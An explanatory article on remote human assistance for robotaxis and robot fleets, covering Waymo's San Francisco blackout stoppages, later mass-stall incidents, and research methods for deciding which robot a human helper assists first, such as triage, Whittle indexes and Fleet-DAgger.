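In Fortune, Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called Waymo's handling of the blackout an "operational management failure". He said that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, but that Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

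Smith mainly criticized what the cars did while they waited. He has argued for four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, so that stopping in a live lane would not automatically qualify. He wrote that a car that pauses there in a way no human driver would should arguably count as level 3 in SAE's classification, meaning that it relies on a person to respond. Waymo presents its cars as level 4, which must reach a safe state without relying on a person.

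The two criticisms assign fault differently, and Waymo's filing supports parts of both. As Koopman said, the software worked as intended, but having the cars wait at the intersection was a design decision. If they had waited somewhere safer, the same backlog would mainly have delayed Waymo's passengers.

Waymo responded that the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions and that it had coordinated closely with the city throughout. The dispatchers' hold times are strong evidence against the claim of close coordination. In its filing, Waymo also said that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its current rulemaking, because the company had already identified improvements.

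Cooper gave a better reason for not suspending service at once. He told the hearing that Waymo's protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips in progress. PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also proved too optimistic. These reasons justify finishing trips that had begun, but not accepting new ones in the affected area after 5 p.m. Continuing service had some value because the outage had also closed train stations, but a car that stalls in front of an ambulance endangers somebody who never chose to ride in it.

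### When a car can stop asking

Waymo's most effective remedy is probably to alert its cars to the outage. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said that cars there would no longer need remote assistance at dark signals. In the example of 1,000 cars, this could remove the work of up to 83 people, and it works equally well for 10,000 cars.

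It also removes a human check. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance to the Chronicle and said the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been free to operate without this check. His claim is plausible, but the check may still have been useful.

Asking a person to confirm that a signal is dark can be worthwhile on an ordinary day and unnecessary in a blackout. Suppose one signal in 10,000 is normally dark. The software recognizes every dark signal, but it also mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one, perhaps because of glare. About half of the signals it classifies as dark are then working and may be red. If the car treats a red signal as a four-way stop, it could drive into the path of fast traffic, so a person should check.

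In a district where nine out of ten signals are dark, the same software would be wrong about only one in 90,000 of the signals it classifies as dark. The outage report gives every car, at the same time, most of the information a remote assistant would have added.

The risk returns if power is restored but the blackout report is out of date. Half of the signals that appear dark to the cars are then working, as on any other day, but the cars no longer request confirmation. Waymo would need to lift the blackout marking promptly and have cars keep requesting confirmation near the edge of the affected area. Cars are also likely to encounter officers directing traffic, since police took over intersections during the blackout. An officer's instructions override the rules of a four-way stop, so a car that cannot interpret them should still request help.

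Waymo can therefore safely drop the confirmation when current outage data confirms that the signal is dark, the car's sensors can track the other traffic, and unusual scenes still trigger a request. The car in Austin would still have needed a human answer before passing the school bus, because it had no independent report of whether the bus's signals were on.

Outsiders would also need to know how often assistants had told cars not to cross. If assistants had prevented a wrong move in one of every 1,000 confirmations, dropping 3,500 confirmations would have allowed three or four wrong moves in one evening, some of which might have been serious. Waymo has the recordings to check this but has not published a result.

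### More people, triage and earlier withdrawal

Outage information helps only with dark signals. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who led the hearing, wanted Waymo to expand its staff and be able to call on a much larger workforce in emergencies. Extra assistants would help with a surge from almost any cause, provided that the cars can still receive their answers. But Waymo suspended service less than an hour after requests surged, so an extra assistant who needed 30 minutes to log in would have missed half of that period, though they could still have helped with the recovery.

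With 2,000 cars in the same blackout, the example would require 167 people instead of 83. Waymo said it has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call, but it did not say how many of them could answer cars' requests. It declined to tell supervisors when its capacity would increase.

Waymo said it had introduced triage for operational problems, which would let staff help a car blocking a fire truck before one at an empty intersection. Triage can prevent the worst waits, though it doesn't reduce the number of requests. Staff can also free the front car in a line first, so that the cars behind it can move when their requests are answered.

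Withdrawing cars also took time, and city reports peaked in the two hours after Waymo suspended service. The blackout had also hit Waymo's own facilities, and one widely shared video showed cars crowded outside a depot in the Mission District. Waymo had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. If a car can find a legal space, parking clears the road and stops the car from sending requests about signals.

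The timing of a withdrawal from service matters more than the order of its steps. Waymo now has an internal alert that detects sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals. If such an alert had automatically stopped new trips in the outage area, fewer cars would have been on the road when the backlog grew. False alarms would cost the company some fares, but it could reopen the area within minutes.

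The city asked the commission to require each company to have emergency plans that scale with its fleet, and to test them in exercises with local agencies. It also wants data on the number, duration and location of stoppages, so that planners can see which streets are likely to jam. An earthquake is a good scenario for the emergency exercises because it could cut power and mobile service together, leaving cars without answers from remote staff or a new outage map.

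### Wuhan, the Fourth of July and the November floods

Three later mass stoppages and flood incidents had causes other than dark signals, so they test the broader remedies. The first involved Apollo Go, a robotaxi service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stalled Apollo Go cars at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026 (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some cars stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, 2026).

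Police blamed a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a Tongji University professor quoted in Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, thought the link between the cars and Baidu's central system had probably broken down. If he was right, a shortage of remote assistants did not start the stoppage, because additional assistants could not have connected to the cars.

Slow human responses may still have lengthened the delay. One passenger's repeated calls to customer service went unanswered, and his car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system in the cabin responded. This suggests that the car could move once it received the right instruction. Baidu has not published enough to show whether the car was waiting for a person to give it.

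On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars became stuck after a fireworks show near the Golden Gate Bridge that drew more than 100,000 people. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported that more than 30 cars blocked parking for hours in the show's only parking area, while Clark's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) put the number affected at around a dozen. Waymo blamed unplanned road closures and congestion. Some cars then ran out of battery power, as Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) also reported.

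Nothing published about that night shows a backlog of requests for remote assistance. A remote assistant cannot suggest a way through a closed road full of people or recharge a flat battery. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* reports that Waymo sent roadside crews and that tow trucks removed some of the cars. If there was a shortage of people, it was probably of these field workers. The larger mistake was letting so many cars enter an area they might be unable to leave, even though organizers had announced the event long before. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that when robotaxis travel in a line and the first is confused, the rest stop behind it. Limiting the number of cars near the show would have reduced that risk without requiring more assistants.

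Federal officials saw the problem as broader than staffing. On July 8, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to developers that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases" and that a car's inability to respond to them was a functional insufficiency. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described a choice between better technology and more remote staff for emergencies. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, covered in KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*, would make companies accountable for their hotlines and for training first responders. A hotline would have helped the dispatchers in December but could not have cleared the July congestion.

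The storm of November 18, 2026 was a better test of early withdrawal. Waymo monitored the forecast, reduced its Bay Area fleet before the storm and paused service around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, one car blocked traffic at a flooded intersection on Oak Street, and another broke down on Bayshore Boulevard. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) mentions several stalled cars and water up to three feet deep.

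These reports describe cars caught by floodwater and give no sign of a staffing failure. Fewer cars stalled than in December, which is encouraging, but the comparison is imperfect because the storm was forecast, unlike the substation fire.

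## Choosing which robot to help first

Triage like the system Waymo introduced after the blackout can greatly shorten the waits that matter most. In the earlier surge example, 68 assistants had about 1,176 cars waiting ten minutes each. Suppose one request in 100 comes from a car that is blocking an ambulance or a fire truck. If assistants always take those requests first, the blocking cars each wait only about half a second for a free assistant, and the other cars wait about six seconds longer on average.

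The operator needs an allocation policy, a rule for deciding which machine gets the next free person. Most policies give each machine a priority score and assign people to the machines with the highest scores. This section covers policies for robots whose driving software stays the same while people help them.

### From a threshold to a ranking

When enough assistants are free, each vehicle can decide on its own whether to request help by comparing its risk with a threshold. But if ten vehicles are over the threshold and only three assistants are free, the threshold doesn't show which three to help. The operator then has to compare the vehicles with each other, so the risk scores must also rank them correctly.

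A threshold only has to separate vehicles that should request help from those that shouldn't, so engineers can tune it separately for each model. Requesting help when the uncertainty score exceeds 0.3 might work well for one model, while a threshold of 0.7 might work well for another. But ranking by raw score would put a vehicle of the second model at 0.6, which doesn't need help, ahead of a vehicle of the first model at 0.5, which does.

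One remedy is to have a single program score every vehicle. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model that runs in a data center. Each vehicle sends its planned path and a description of the lanes and objects it has detected, which takes about 40 kilobytes instead of the 25 megabytes needed for camera images. The program returns a short explanation for the remote assistant and an urgency score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is immediate danger.

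On 1,982 recorded examples, the program got 12.1 percent of the scores wrong, compared with 13.6 to 16.1 percent for general-purpose models. Peng and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it was below the human label or more than two points above it, because missing an urgent case is usually worse than a false alarm. However, most of the examples showed ordinary human driving, and only 289 used a plan the researchers swapped for a different maneuver. If nearly all the human plans deserved low scores and nearly all the swapped ones high scores, a program that gave every vehicle a 2 would be wrong only about 15 percent of the time.

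This error rate also doesn't measure whether the program puts vehicles in the right order. If two vehicles should score 8 and 9 and the program scores them 10 and 9, both scores count as correct, but the less urgent vehicle goes first. The program takes 4.4 seconds to respond, during which a car going 50 kilometers an hour travels about 61 meters, so it is better suited to ranking vehicles that are stuck, or soon will be, than to preventing collisions.

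### Need and benefit

An urgency score measures how much trouble a vehicle is in, which can differ from how much a person can help. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a robot with a broken wheel needs help but can't benefit from it. Another robot may look just as stuck but be about to free itself.

The benefit of helping a robot is also easy to misjudge. Suppose robots A and B are both stuck. Each minute, A has a 20 percent chance of getting free alone and an 80 percent chance with help. B has a 1 percent chance alone and a 50 percent chance with help. If the chance is the same every minute, the expected number of minutes until a robot gets free is one divided by that chance.

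| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting free each minute, alone | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Chance of getting free each minute, with help | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Increase from help | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Expected minutes stuck, alone | 5 | 100 |
| Expected minutes stuck, with help | 1.25 | 2 |
| Minutes saved by help | 3.75 | 98 |
| Minutes saved per minute of help | 3 | 49 |

An assistant with time for only one robot should help B, because help saves B about 98 minutes and A only about 4. An assistant who looked only one minute ahead would choose A, because help raises A's chance of getting free within that minute by more.

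The 98-minute figure is relative to giving no help at all. If the assistant can help both robots in turn and no other robots are waiting, the order hardly matters. The two robots stand still for an expected total of 4.50 minutes if B goes first and 4.47 minutes if A does. The order matters when many other robots are waiting, because A will probably have freed itself by the time anyone could get to it, while B will still be stuck.

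The table treats every minute of standing still as equally harmful. If A blocks a traffic lane and B is on a grass verge, the operator should multiply the last row by the harm each robot does per minute. A should go first if it does more than about 16 times as much harm per minute as B.

### Predicted time until a robot stops

An operator who helps a robot before it stops can prevent a delay. Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2013), in *Supervisory control of multiple social robots for navigation*, studied one operator supervising several robots that move among people, and tested their system in a shopping mall. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes their method as estimating how long each robot has until it stops and giving priority to the one with the least time left. The estimates are in seconds, so they can be compared across robots.

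Software can also lengthen the time before a robot needs help. Zheng and colleagues studied what speeds people accept from a robot and found that people tolerate a slow robot better if it entertains them by talking. They used these results in an algorithm that adjusts the robots' behavior in advance. Slowing down is one useful adjustment. A robot 10 meters from an obstacle reaches it in 10 seconds at one meter per second and in 20 seconds at half that speed. If the operator needs another 15 seconds to finish with a different robot, the slower robot may not have to stop.

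Helping the robot with the earliest deadline first works well when the operator can reach every robot roughly on time, because it keeps the worst delay as short as possible. It can work badly when the operator is overloaded. Suppose one robot will stop in 10 seconds and needs five minutes of help, while four others will stop in 20 seconds and need 20 seconds of help each. The five robots stand still for a total of about 27 minutes if the operator helps the robot with the earliest deadline first, but only about eight minutes if the operator helps it last.

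The rule also cannot rank robots that have already stopped, because they all have no time left. An operator with hundreds of stopped cars would need a different score.

### Learning from a person's choices

Software can learn which robot to help from examples of good decisions, so engineers don't have to write down what makes a robot worth helping. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a person can choose sensibly among four robots but loses track of twelve. They therefore recorded people's choices among four robots and trained software to make similar choices among twelve.

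The method assumes that the person gives each robot *i* an unspoken score *φᵢ* and chooses it with probability

*P*(*i*) = exp(*φᵢ*) / (exp(*φ*₁) + … + exp(*φₙ*)).

If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the person chooses them about 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent of the time. A neural network calculates the score from a robot's position, angle and health, and is trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

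The formula compares robots, which matters because a robot that the person passed over may still have needed help. Swamy and colleagues tested this against a simpler model that learned a yes-or-no answer for each robot and treated every robot the person didn't choose as needing no help. They replaced the person with a skilled program so that they would know the right answers. A robot's true score was the expected gain from having the program in control instead of the robot's own software, so it measured benefit rather than need. With twelve robots, the learned ranking picked the same robot as the true score 79 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the yes-or-no model and about 8 percent for picking at random.

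Twelve people then each guided twelve simulated robots through a video game with hazards and health packs. In some trials, they chose which robot to control. In others, the software switched them every 15 time steps to the robot with the highest score, and the robots did significantly better. Participants also agreed more strongly that guiding the robots was easy, averaging 4.50 on a seven-point scale with automatic switching and 2.92 when they chose for themselves. In a pilot, Swamy and colleagues had only highlighted the suggested robot, but this tended to confuse people, who preferred automatic switching.

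The learned scores differed from person to person. One participant's model gave higher scores to robots near the goal and another's to robots near health packs, because the robots each participant had trained tended to fail there. The ranking can therefore adapt to the weaknesses of particular robots' software, but it may become outdated when that software improves. It also copies the person's misjudgments, such as always rushing to the most dramatic scene.

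Software at Waymo assigns each request to a remote assistant, so the company's ordinary records contain no examples of assistants choosing which car to help first. Waymo could collect such choices by showing experienced assistants four recorded requests side by side and asking which they would answer first. But Swamy and colleagues caution that people may change their strategy as the number of robots grows, so choices among four requests on a quiet day may be a poor guide to the best choice among 400 during a blackout.

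### Putting a price on human attention

Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, used a model of what each robot will do with and without help to calculate the benefit of helping it. Their robots deliver packages in a simulated city, moving from one waypoint to the next. At each time step, a robot may move on, stay where it is or enter a fault state, which it cannot leave without a person's help. The probability of each outcome depends on the waypoint and on whether a person is helping. Because help also changes the chance of a fault, helping a moving robot may do more good than helping a stopped one.

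Computing the best allocation for every combination of robot states is possible in principle but impractical, because there are far too many combinations. A robot with seven waypoints has 15 possible states, two at each waypoint and one at the goal, so 25 robots have 15²⁵ combinations, or more than 10²⁹.

Dahiya and colleagues treated the choice of which robot to help as a restless bandit problem. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among several "arms" but can pull only a few at a time. In the classic version, an arm changes only when the player pulls it, but in a restless bandit the other arms keep changing too, as robots do when they drive or get stuck without help.

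In 1988, the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a solution that replaces the limit on how many arms a player can pull with a penalty for each pull. For robots, this means subtracting a penalty *λ* from a robot's reward for each time step of human help, with no limit on how many robots can be helped at once. The problem can then be solved separately for each robot by finding the states in which help is worth the penalty. The Whittle index of a state is the smallest penalty at which the robot does just as well without help. At every step, people help the robots with the highest indexes, as long as these are positive.

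For robots A and B, the calculation takes one line each. Let a minute of standing still cost 1. With help, A is stuck for 1.25 minutes on average, and each of those minutes costs 1 + *λ*. Without help, it is stuck for five minutes that cost 1 each. The two are equal when

1.25 × (1 + *λ*) = 5, which gives *λ* = 3.

For B, 2 × (1 + *λ*) = 100 gives *λ* = 49. These figures match the last row of the earlier table, so in this simple case the Whittle index equals the minutes saved per minute of help.

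The index is meaningful only if the problem is "indexable", meaning that as the charge rises, a robot stops using help in more and more states and never resumes it in any of them. This condition can fail when a fault takes a person a long time to repair but a moment of help beforehand would prevent it. A higher charge greatly increases the total charge for the repair, so preventing the fault may become worthwhile when it wasn't before. No single charge then separates the cases where help is worthwhile from those where it isn't.

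Dahiya and colleagues derived a test for indexability that software can apply to each state of each robot separately. Robots always pass if a person can guide them straight from a fault to the next waypoint. If the person must first reset the robot, passing requires that faults be rare enough and that resets succeed often enough. In one example, a reset needed at least a 14.6 percent chance of success per time step. The test is stricter than necessary. In one set of 1,000 randomly generated problems, 940 were indexable but only 452 passed.

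The simulations compared the Whittle index with simpler policies. The times in the table are for choosing which of nine robots get help from three people.

| Policy | Who gets help | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Any robot in a fault state, at random if there are too many | — |
| One-step look-ahead | The robots that gain most if nobody helps after this step | 0.64 seconds |
| Two-step look-ahead | The same, but planning help for two steps | 62 seconds |
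| Largest benefit | The robots that gain most from help now, with no charge for scarcity | 4.9 microseconds |
| Whittle index | The robots for which help is worth the highest charge | 1.7 microseconds |

Of these policies, the Whittle index produced the lowest costs and the reactive policy the highest. In problems small enough to solve exactly, with up to four robots and two people, the Whittle index's cost was at most 1.13 times the optimum.

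This method is fast because software calculates the indexes in advance, one robot at a time. Twenty-five robots with 15 states each need only 375 indexes. During operation, the software looks up one index per robot and picks the robot with the highest. The method also suits a fleet whose size and staffing change through the day. Adding a robot doesn't change the indexes of the others, and when another person comes on duty, the software takes one more robot from the top of the list.

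### When the best order depends on who else is waiting

A score calculated for each robot separately cannot always give the best order. Helping A first was very slightly better when only A and B were waiting, even though B had a much higher index. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves a general version of this for AI agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can either look for it or ask the person. Robotaxis face a similar choice when they may resolve a request themselves before an assistant answers.

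In their example, the person can answer one question per period. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for task X, 1 for Y and 0.5 for Z. X's agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the answer alone, and Y's agent has a 10 percent chance. Only the person can answer Z's question. The table shows the expected total penalty for each choice.

| Tasks waiting | Answer X first | Answer Y first | Answer Z first |
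|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 6.100 | 6.135 | — |
| X, Y and Z | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only tasks X and Y are waiting, the person should answer X first, because delaying it would do more harm. If Z joins the queue, the person should answer Y first, because X's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for Z. X and Y haven't changed, so a score based only on each task's own data would rank them the same way both times and be wrong in one case.

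The wrong choice raises the total cost by less than 1 percent with two tasks and by about 4 percent with three. An imperfect score could therefore be a large improvement for an operator that now answers requests in order of arrival. Wang and colleagues do better by calculating exactly how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and adding up these costs. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, their method came within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible cost on average, and its costs were 18 to 31 percent lower than those of three common rules for when to ask. A fleet with 100 waiting cars has 4,950 pairs, so the method would have to work at a much larger scale than in these tests.

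The order matters more when a person has to travel to each robot, because helping one changes the distance to the others. In *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell (2022) simulated a farm where robots drive between rows of crops and get stuck on weeds and fallen plants. Their method plans a whole route for the supervisor, weighing the extra distance each robot could cover after a visit against the walking time. The supervisor goes to the first robot on the route, and the software then plans again.

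With six robots and the least reliable driving software, the farm work took 906 time steps on average with route planning. It took 929 when the supervisor always went to the nearest stuck robot, and 967 with the Gittins index, an older index related to Whittle's that accounted for only the next visit. It took 1,190 when the supervisor chose the robot with the largest immediate gain, because the supervisor spent so much time walking back and forth. An operator could get most of the improvement by sending field workers to the nearest stuck robot.

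Route planning also made individual robots wait longer, because the planned route sometimes skipped a nearby robot to save walking later. Longer waits are acceptable among rows of crops, but a tow-truck crew in a city would have to give more weight to a car that is blocking traffic, even if it is far away.

### Forecasting the work and choosing the person

An operator can also account for the human help a robot may need before sending it out. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) studies hospitals where staff can carry a delivery themselves or send a robot, which may need their support. For each new delivery, the software simulates the queue with a human carrier and with each idle robot, including the resulting support jobs for staff. If there is a tie, it chooses the human carrier. Because robots are slower than people, it sends one mainly when this reduces lateness across the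 whole queue. The paper compares this method with a threshold rule that leaves out the support work and sends a robot if the new delivery has enough time to spare.

When its assistants are busy, a robotaxi company could use the same idea by declining trips through streets where its cars often request help. It could also change the routes its cars take. In a thesis, Dahiya looks for the fastest route when there are limits on how long a robot may wait for assistance at each point. A slightly slower street with a shoulder may then be better than a fast one where a stopped car would block the only lane.

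The methods described so far decide which robot to help but treat the helpers as interchangeable. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, estimate how well each person deals with robot failures and update the estimates as results come in. Their software combines these estimates with the urgency of the task and each person's current workload, then assigns the failure to the person with the highest expected reward. In simulations and user studies, robots stood idle for significantly less time than with random assignment, and the work was spread more evenly. Random assignment is a weak baseline, though, and Waymo would probably gain less because it already limits requests to assistants certified for them.

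### Uncertain predictions and the cost of switching

Most of these rankings depend on predictions of what a robot would do without help, and small errors in those predictions can have a large effect. If B's chance of freeing itself were 10 percent a minute instead of 1 percent, its index would fall from 49 to 4, barely above A's.

The chance that a stuck car will recover without help is hard to measure because a good operator seldom leaves one alone. Waymo can use its records to count the cars that resolve a request within seconds, before an assistant answers, but not to tell how long the others would have stayed stuck, because somebody helped them. Cars do wait a long time during a surge in requests, but conditions then may differ from those on other days. A company could get better data by delaying help at random for cars that are safely parked and empty.

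Dahiya and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming that a robot in a fault state never recovers alone. That assumption also removes the difference between A and B that made their order matter. Their simulated robots followed exactly the probabilities the software used to calculate the indexes, so the results show how well the ranking works when those probabilities are correct. Peng and colleagues face a different source of error. Each vehicle describes only what it has detected, so the program in the data center cannot account for a pedestrian the vehicle has missed.

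Another common assumption is that the machines don't affect each other, which is false when stopped cars block one another, as they did in San Francisco. An operator can partly correct for this by giving the front car the combined index of the whole line. If five cars in a line each have an index of 3, the front car would get 15 and the others 0 until it moves.

Ranking by benefit can also keep the same robots at the bottom of the list for as long as the surge lasts. A passenger in a low-ranked car might wait an hour while assistants help higher-ranked ones. The operator can prevent this by making the harm per minute rise with the time a car has already waited. The software must then calculate an index for more states, but it can still handle each car separately.

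Dahiya and colleagues also let people switch between robots at every time step without penalty, but a person needs time to understand each new scene. Suppose an assistant has 30 seconds left on one car when another requests help that will take 60 seconds, and would need ten seconds to reorient on returning to the first car. Switching at once gets the second car moving 30 seconds sooner but delays the first by 70 seconds. This is worthwhile only if each second of delay does more than 2.3 times as much harm to the second car as to the first. If the assistant instead switched whenever another robot scored slightly higher, two robots with nearly equal scores could keep the assistant going back and forth. Hoque and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum time for each intervention.

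The drawbacks of switching matter most to small operators. In the pool of 68 assistants, a car that urgently needs help can get it almost at once without interrupting anyone. An operator with one assistant for 20 delivery robots must either interrupt a session or make the urgent robot wait.

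## Fleet-DAgger: allocating people while the robots learn

When a robot's software stays the same, a remote assistance session helps only that robot and those waiting behind it. If engineers also use the session as training data, it can improve every robot that runs the same software. The best robot to help first may therefore be the one whose session would provide the most useful training data. Hoque and colleagues named this problem interactive fleet learning and proposed a family of methods, called Fleet-DAgger, for allocating people to robots.

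### Corrections as training data

Fleet-DAgger takes its name from DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", an older method for training a single robot. Software that only imitates recorded demonstrations makes small errors, which add up until the robot reaches situations that no demonstration covers. If every demonstration keeps a delivery robot in the middle of the sidewalk, the software has no example of how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the robot acts, a person supplies the right action for the situations it reaches, and engineers retrain the software on the old and new examples together.

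Such corrections can improve performance far more than extra demonstrations. *SOP* (2026), a paper on training a fleet of two-armed robots together, tested both methods on software trained on half of the available data. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6 to 61.2 percent, while three hours of operating the robots with corrections raised it from 57.1 to 80 percent.

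In interactive fleet learning, *N* robots work independently but share one policy, the software that turns what a robot observes into its next action. A much smaller number of people, *M*, can steer or reset the robots. Steering means driving a robot remotely, rather than advising it as Waymo's assistants do, and each steering action becomes a training example. A person has to reset a robot that is in a state it cannot leave, such as lying on the floor. A reset takes a fixed number of time steps and adds no training data.

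At each step *t*, the allocation policy fills in a table *α*ₜ with a row for every robot and a column for every person. The entry *αᵢⱼ* is 1 if person *j* is helping robot *i* and 0 if not. The table must satisfy

Σⱼ *αᵢⱼ* ≤ 1 for every robot *i*, and Σᵢ *αᵢⱼ* ≤ 1 for every person *j*.

The first condition gives each robot at most one person, and the second gives each person at most one robot.

### Return on human effort

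Hoque and colleagues look for the allocation policy with the highest return on human effort, which they define as

E[(*M* / *N*) × Σ *r*ₜ / (1 + Σ ‖*α*ₜ‖²)].

*r*ₜ is the reward that all the robots together earn at step *t*, for example one point per finished task. ‖*α*ₜ‖² is the sum of the squared entries in the table. Because every entry is 0 or 1, this equals the number of people helping at that step. Each Σ adds the values from all the steps in the period, and the 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps. E is the average over the different ways the period could turn out. The factor *M* / *N* turns the fraction into reward per robot divided by effort per person.

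Suppose 100 robots and ten people finish 800 tasks with 40,000 person-steps of help. The experiments count human time in hundreds of steps, so the return is 0.1 × 800 / (400 + 1), or about 0.2. If the robots then finish another 1,200 tasks with only 10,000 more person-steps, the return for the whole period rises to about 0.4. The return rises when the number of finished tasks grows by a larger percentage than the human time used.

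The measure is less suitable for deciding how many people to employ, because it counts only the time they spend helping. Adding ten people who never helped anyone would double *M* and therefore double the return, even though the employer would have to pay them. The ratio is also erratic when people give very little help. In one test, a policy that seldom requested help had a high return early on despite completing few tasks.

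Failures lower the return only through lost tasks and reset time. That may be adequate for a dropped cube, but a robotaxi operator would have to subtract the harm of a collision from the reward. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing failures could be a better objective where safety is critical.

### A single time step

Fleet-DAgger gives every robot a priority score of zero or more and sorts the robots by score. Suppose three people supervise the fleet, and resets and steering sessions each last at least five steps. The first person is two steps into a reset and continues, even if another robot now has a higher score. The second has been steering a robot for three steps and also continues.

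The third person has just finished five steps of steering and can move. They next help the robot with the highest score among those without a person, which may be the one they were just steering. If all of those robots score zero, the third person helps none of them. The method sets scores below a threshold to zero, so it decides which robots should get help as well as which should get it first.

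The minimum session length affects how much the robots learn. In simulations, a minimum of five steps gave a higher return than a minimum of one step or minimums of 20 or more. People who leave too early may have to come back. In a very long session, most of the examples come from situations the person has steered the robot into, so the examples resemble ordinary demonstrations.

### Why stuck robots wait at first

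Hoque and colleagues compared five ways of setting the priority score:

| Method | Who gets help |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Stuck robots only, and only resets |
| Random | Robots chosen at random |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | The most uncertain robots, then stuck ones |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | Robots with the highest mix of uncertainty and estimated chance of failing the task, then stuck ones |
| C.U.R. | Stuck robots, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck |

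To measure uncertainty, the researchers trained several neural networks on different parts of the data. If the networks output very different actions, the training data probably contains little about that situation. The researchers measured risk with a separate network, trained on recorded failures, that estimates the probability that a robot will get stuck.

Fleet-DAgger proposed a method called C.U.R., which stands for constraint, uncertainty and risk. The method normally puts stuck robots first, but it gives them a score of zero during an initial period, which lasted between 250 and 2,500 of the 10,000 steps in the simulations, because the robots' early policy is so poor that a reset achieves little. Simulated humanoids trained only on demonstrations fell about once every 80 steps, so a five-step reset gave about 80 steps of bad walking and no training data. Five steps of steering another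 robot would have produced five training examples for the whole fleet.

Leaving robots on the floor makes sense in a simulator, where they block no one. A robotaxi company could not leave its stalled cars at intersections while its staff collected better training data elsewhere, so the initial period should happen in a simulator or on a closed site, before the robots operate around the public.

### One hundred simulated robots

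The main experiments used 100 robots and ten supervisors in three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a four-fingered hand turning a cube. The supervisors were programs that had already learned the tasks by trial and error. C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other methods and achieved up to 8.8 times their return on human effort. Its lead was smaller in the hand task, where it also needed more resets than the others. The hands were still so unskilled that they usually dropped the cube again after a reset.

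These figures describe the fleet while people were steering it. Hoque and colleagues also ran the trained robots for another 10,000 steps in which the supervisors could only reset them. The last column of the table shows the offered load from these resets, at five steps each.

| Task | Training | Tasks completed | Resets | Supervisors kept busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Demonstrations only | 0 | 11,925 | 6.0 |
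| | Random allocation | 746 | 340 | 0.17 |
| | C.U.R. | 771 | 289 | 0.14 |
| Four-legged robot | Demonstrations only | 33 | 1,134 | 0.57 |
| | Random allocation | 207 | 232 | 0.12 |
| | C.U.R. | 257 | 64 | 0.03 |
| Hand | Demonstrations only | 70 | 523 | 0.26 |
| | Random allocation | 7,360 | 2,954 | 1.48 |
| | C.U.R. | 6,033 | 2,344 | 1.17 |

Corrections reduced the supervision the humanoids needed from six people to a small part of one person's time. How the supervisors chose which humanoid to help mattered much less. C.U.R.'s lead over random allocation was no larger than the variation between runs, and in the hand task random allocation produced the better policy, perhaps because it covered a wider variety of situations. An operator that mainly wants good training data may therefore gain less from a priority score than the figure of 8.8 suggests.

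After training with C.U.R., the hands completed 86 times as many tasks as they did after demonstrations alone. They therefore needed more resets in total, even though resets per completed task fell from about 7.5 to 0.4. Woowa's delivery robots also needed less help per task but more overall.

Having too few supervisors can also slow the robots' learning. When Hoque and colleagues gave the 100 walking robots a single supervisor, the robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them. The supervisor had hardly any time left for steering, the only help that makes falls less frequent. Ten supervisors gave the highest return, and going from 25 to 50 made almost no difference. An operator that understaffs a new fleet may therefore keep its workload high for longer.

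### Four real arms and two people

In the physical experiment, four robot arms at two sites half a mile apart pushed cubes toward targets. Two people supervised them, steering the arms over the internet and putting a cube back by hand when it hit the edge or went out of reach. C.U.R. again did best on every measure, but by a small margin.

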